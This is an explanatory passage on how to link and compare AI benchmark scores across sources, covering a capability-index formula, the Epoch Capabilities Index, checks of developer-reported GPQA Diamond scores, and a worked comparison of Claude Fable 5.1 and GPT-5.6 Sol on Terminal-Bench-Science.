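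A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65, and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-5 should score 88% and GPT-4 should score 23%.

The formula extends the odds calculation above. On any one benchmark, the logarithm of the odds ratio between two models equals the slope times the difference in their capabilities. The slope is needed because the same difference in capability changes scores more on some benchmarks than on others.

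Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the published ones. Because only relative values matter, they set the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would have been only weakly connected to the rest.

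The formula fits well enough for broad comparisons. The average R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from their average by 20 points, predictions with an R² of 0.81 would still typically be off by almost 9 points.

For a stronger test, Ho and colleagues compared the estimated capabilities with models' time horizons, which had played no part in the estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimated capabilities predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data.

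The main limitation is that one number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Someone choosing a model for programming should therefore give more weight to its programming benchmarks than to its general capability score.

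Linking also doesn't correct flaws in the original scores. Many came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, and where a model had results under several settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest. The estimated difficulty of new benchmarks is probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. Scores near the ends of the curve also carry little information. At 95%, a one-point error in the score shifts the estimated capability about five times as much as at 50%.

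Epoch AI keeps a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks. Because developers may publish only their most flattering results, Epoch AI also includes its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they are flattering. An index value doesn't correspond to any one percentage. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has a value of about 142, and Epoch AI lists it at 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

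Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Two index values are comparable only if they come from the same calculation. Anthropic has its own version with many internal benchmarks. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the values from Anthropic's version aren't comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two sets of data.

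### When published scores agree

Scores from different sources sometimes match well. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight leading models, each from a different developer. The last column below shows the smallest difference that would have been significant in Epoch AI's test.

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
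| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The result is good evidence against gross exaggeration, since the test would probably have detected an inflation of 10 points in any of these scores. (Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed.)

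GPQA Diamond scores are relatively easy to compare. The test is short and multiple-choice, so testers have little reason to run only part of it. It needs no agent scaffold, and a simple program can check the chosen letter. Different reasonable prompts also seem to give similar scores. Even so, Anthropic's score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 points above Epoch AI's. Agreement between studies on GPQA Diamond is little reason to expect agreement on agent benchmarks, or on FrontierMath, where OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3-mini were 21 points apart.

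A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two scores are the same. If a developer had inflated a score by 3 points, a test with a standard error of 2.7 would have detected it only about one time in five. Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favor. That average has a standard error of about 1 point, so it is compatible both with no inflation and with inflation of 3 points.

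We can conclude that two scores agree only if every value in the confidence interval for their difference is too small to matter. For GPT-5, the interval runs from −3.1 to 5.5 points. Either source is probably adequate for these models when the goal is to distinguish models 10 points apart on GPQA Diamond, but neither is adequate for a 2-point gap.

The test's standard error is also not quite the right measure for comparing the two runs, because it includes error from the choice of questions, which both runs shared, and leaves out the chance variation in the developers' own runs.

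### One pair of scores from start to finish

In September 2026, Anthropic published a score of 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of 70 scientific research tasks. The benchmark's own leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4% but has no result for Fable 5.1. A reader comparing the two scores needs to know whether the 30-point gap reflects a real difference between the models.

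Both scores are for version 0.1, and task-specific tests grade the attempts, so there is no judge to compare. The leaderboard score for GPT-5.6 Sol averages three attempts per task, run in Codex. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's table and gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, but not the number of attempts or Anthropic's scaffold.

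A score's decimals can help show how many times each task was attempted. With 70 tasks and three attempts each, a score of 52.6% is impossible, because 110 successes out of 210 give 52.4% and 111 give 52.9%. Ten attempts per task would fit all three scores that Anthropic reports for its own models, so it probably ran all ten.

Anthropic's table also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4%, the same score as on the leaderboard. An independent run would be unlikely to match to the decimal, so Anthropic probably copied the score. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore can't serve as an anchor.

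There is no sign of missing tasks. Fable 5.1's safeguards sent some biology tasks to Opus 5 and some cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this probably lowered the model's scores, which would not explain its lead. There is no known limit on how much the scaffolds could have affected the scores.

**Anchors.** Two other Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, have different scores in the two sources and apparently ran in both.

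| | Anthropic | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | probably copied | 22.4% |
| Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |

Fable 5.1's lead is (52.6 − 29.0) − (22.4 − 30.0), or 31.2 points, with Opus 5 as the anchor, and 26.9 points with Fable 5 as the anchor. Adjusting the odds instead of the raw scores gives leads of about 31 and 26 points, so the scale's limits at 0 and 100% don't distort the comparison much here.

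To be cautious, the reader can use a standard error of 4.5 points for each of Anthropic's scores and treat the leaderboard's three attempts per task as one. The standard errors of the two leads are then 9.8 and 9.5 points, and their 95% intervals begin at 12 and 8 points.

Both anchors are Anthropic's models, so they can't show whether Codex lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The difference in scaffolds would have to be worth about 27 points or more to cancel the lead, well above the effects that testers have measured on SWE-bench. Fable 5.1 may also have been trained on some of the tasks, which contributors develop in public on GitHub. The anchors wouldn't reveal that advantage if the older models lacked it.

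Fable 5.1 very probably beats GPT-5.6 Sol on these 70 tasks in the setups used for the published scores, most likely by 20 points or more. The scores don't show how large the lead would be in a shared scaffold or on new tasks.

The same two sources don't show whether the older Fable 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's table puts Fable 5 ahead by 2.3 points, but that lead depends on the copied score. On the leaderboard, where both models ran under the same rules, Fable 5 is 1 point behind, a difference of two successes in 210 attempts.
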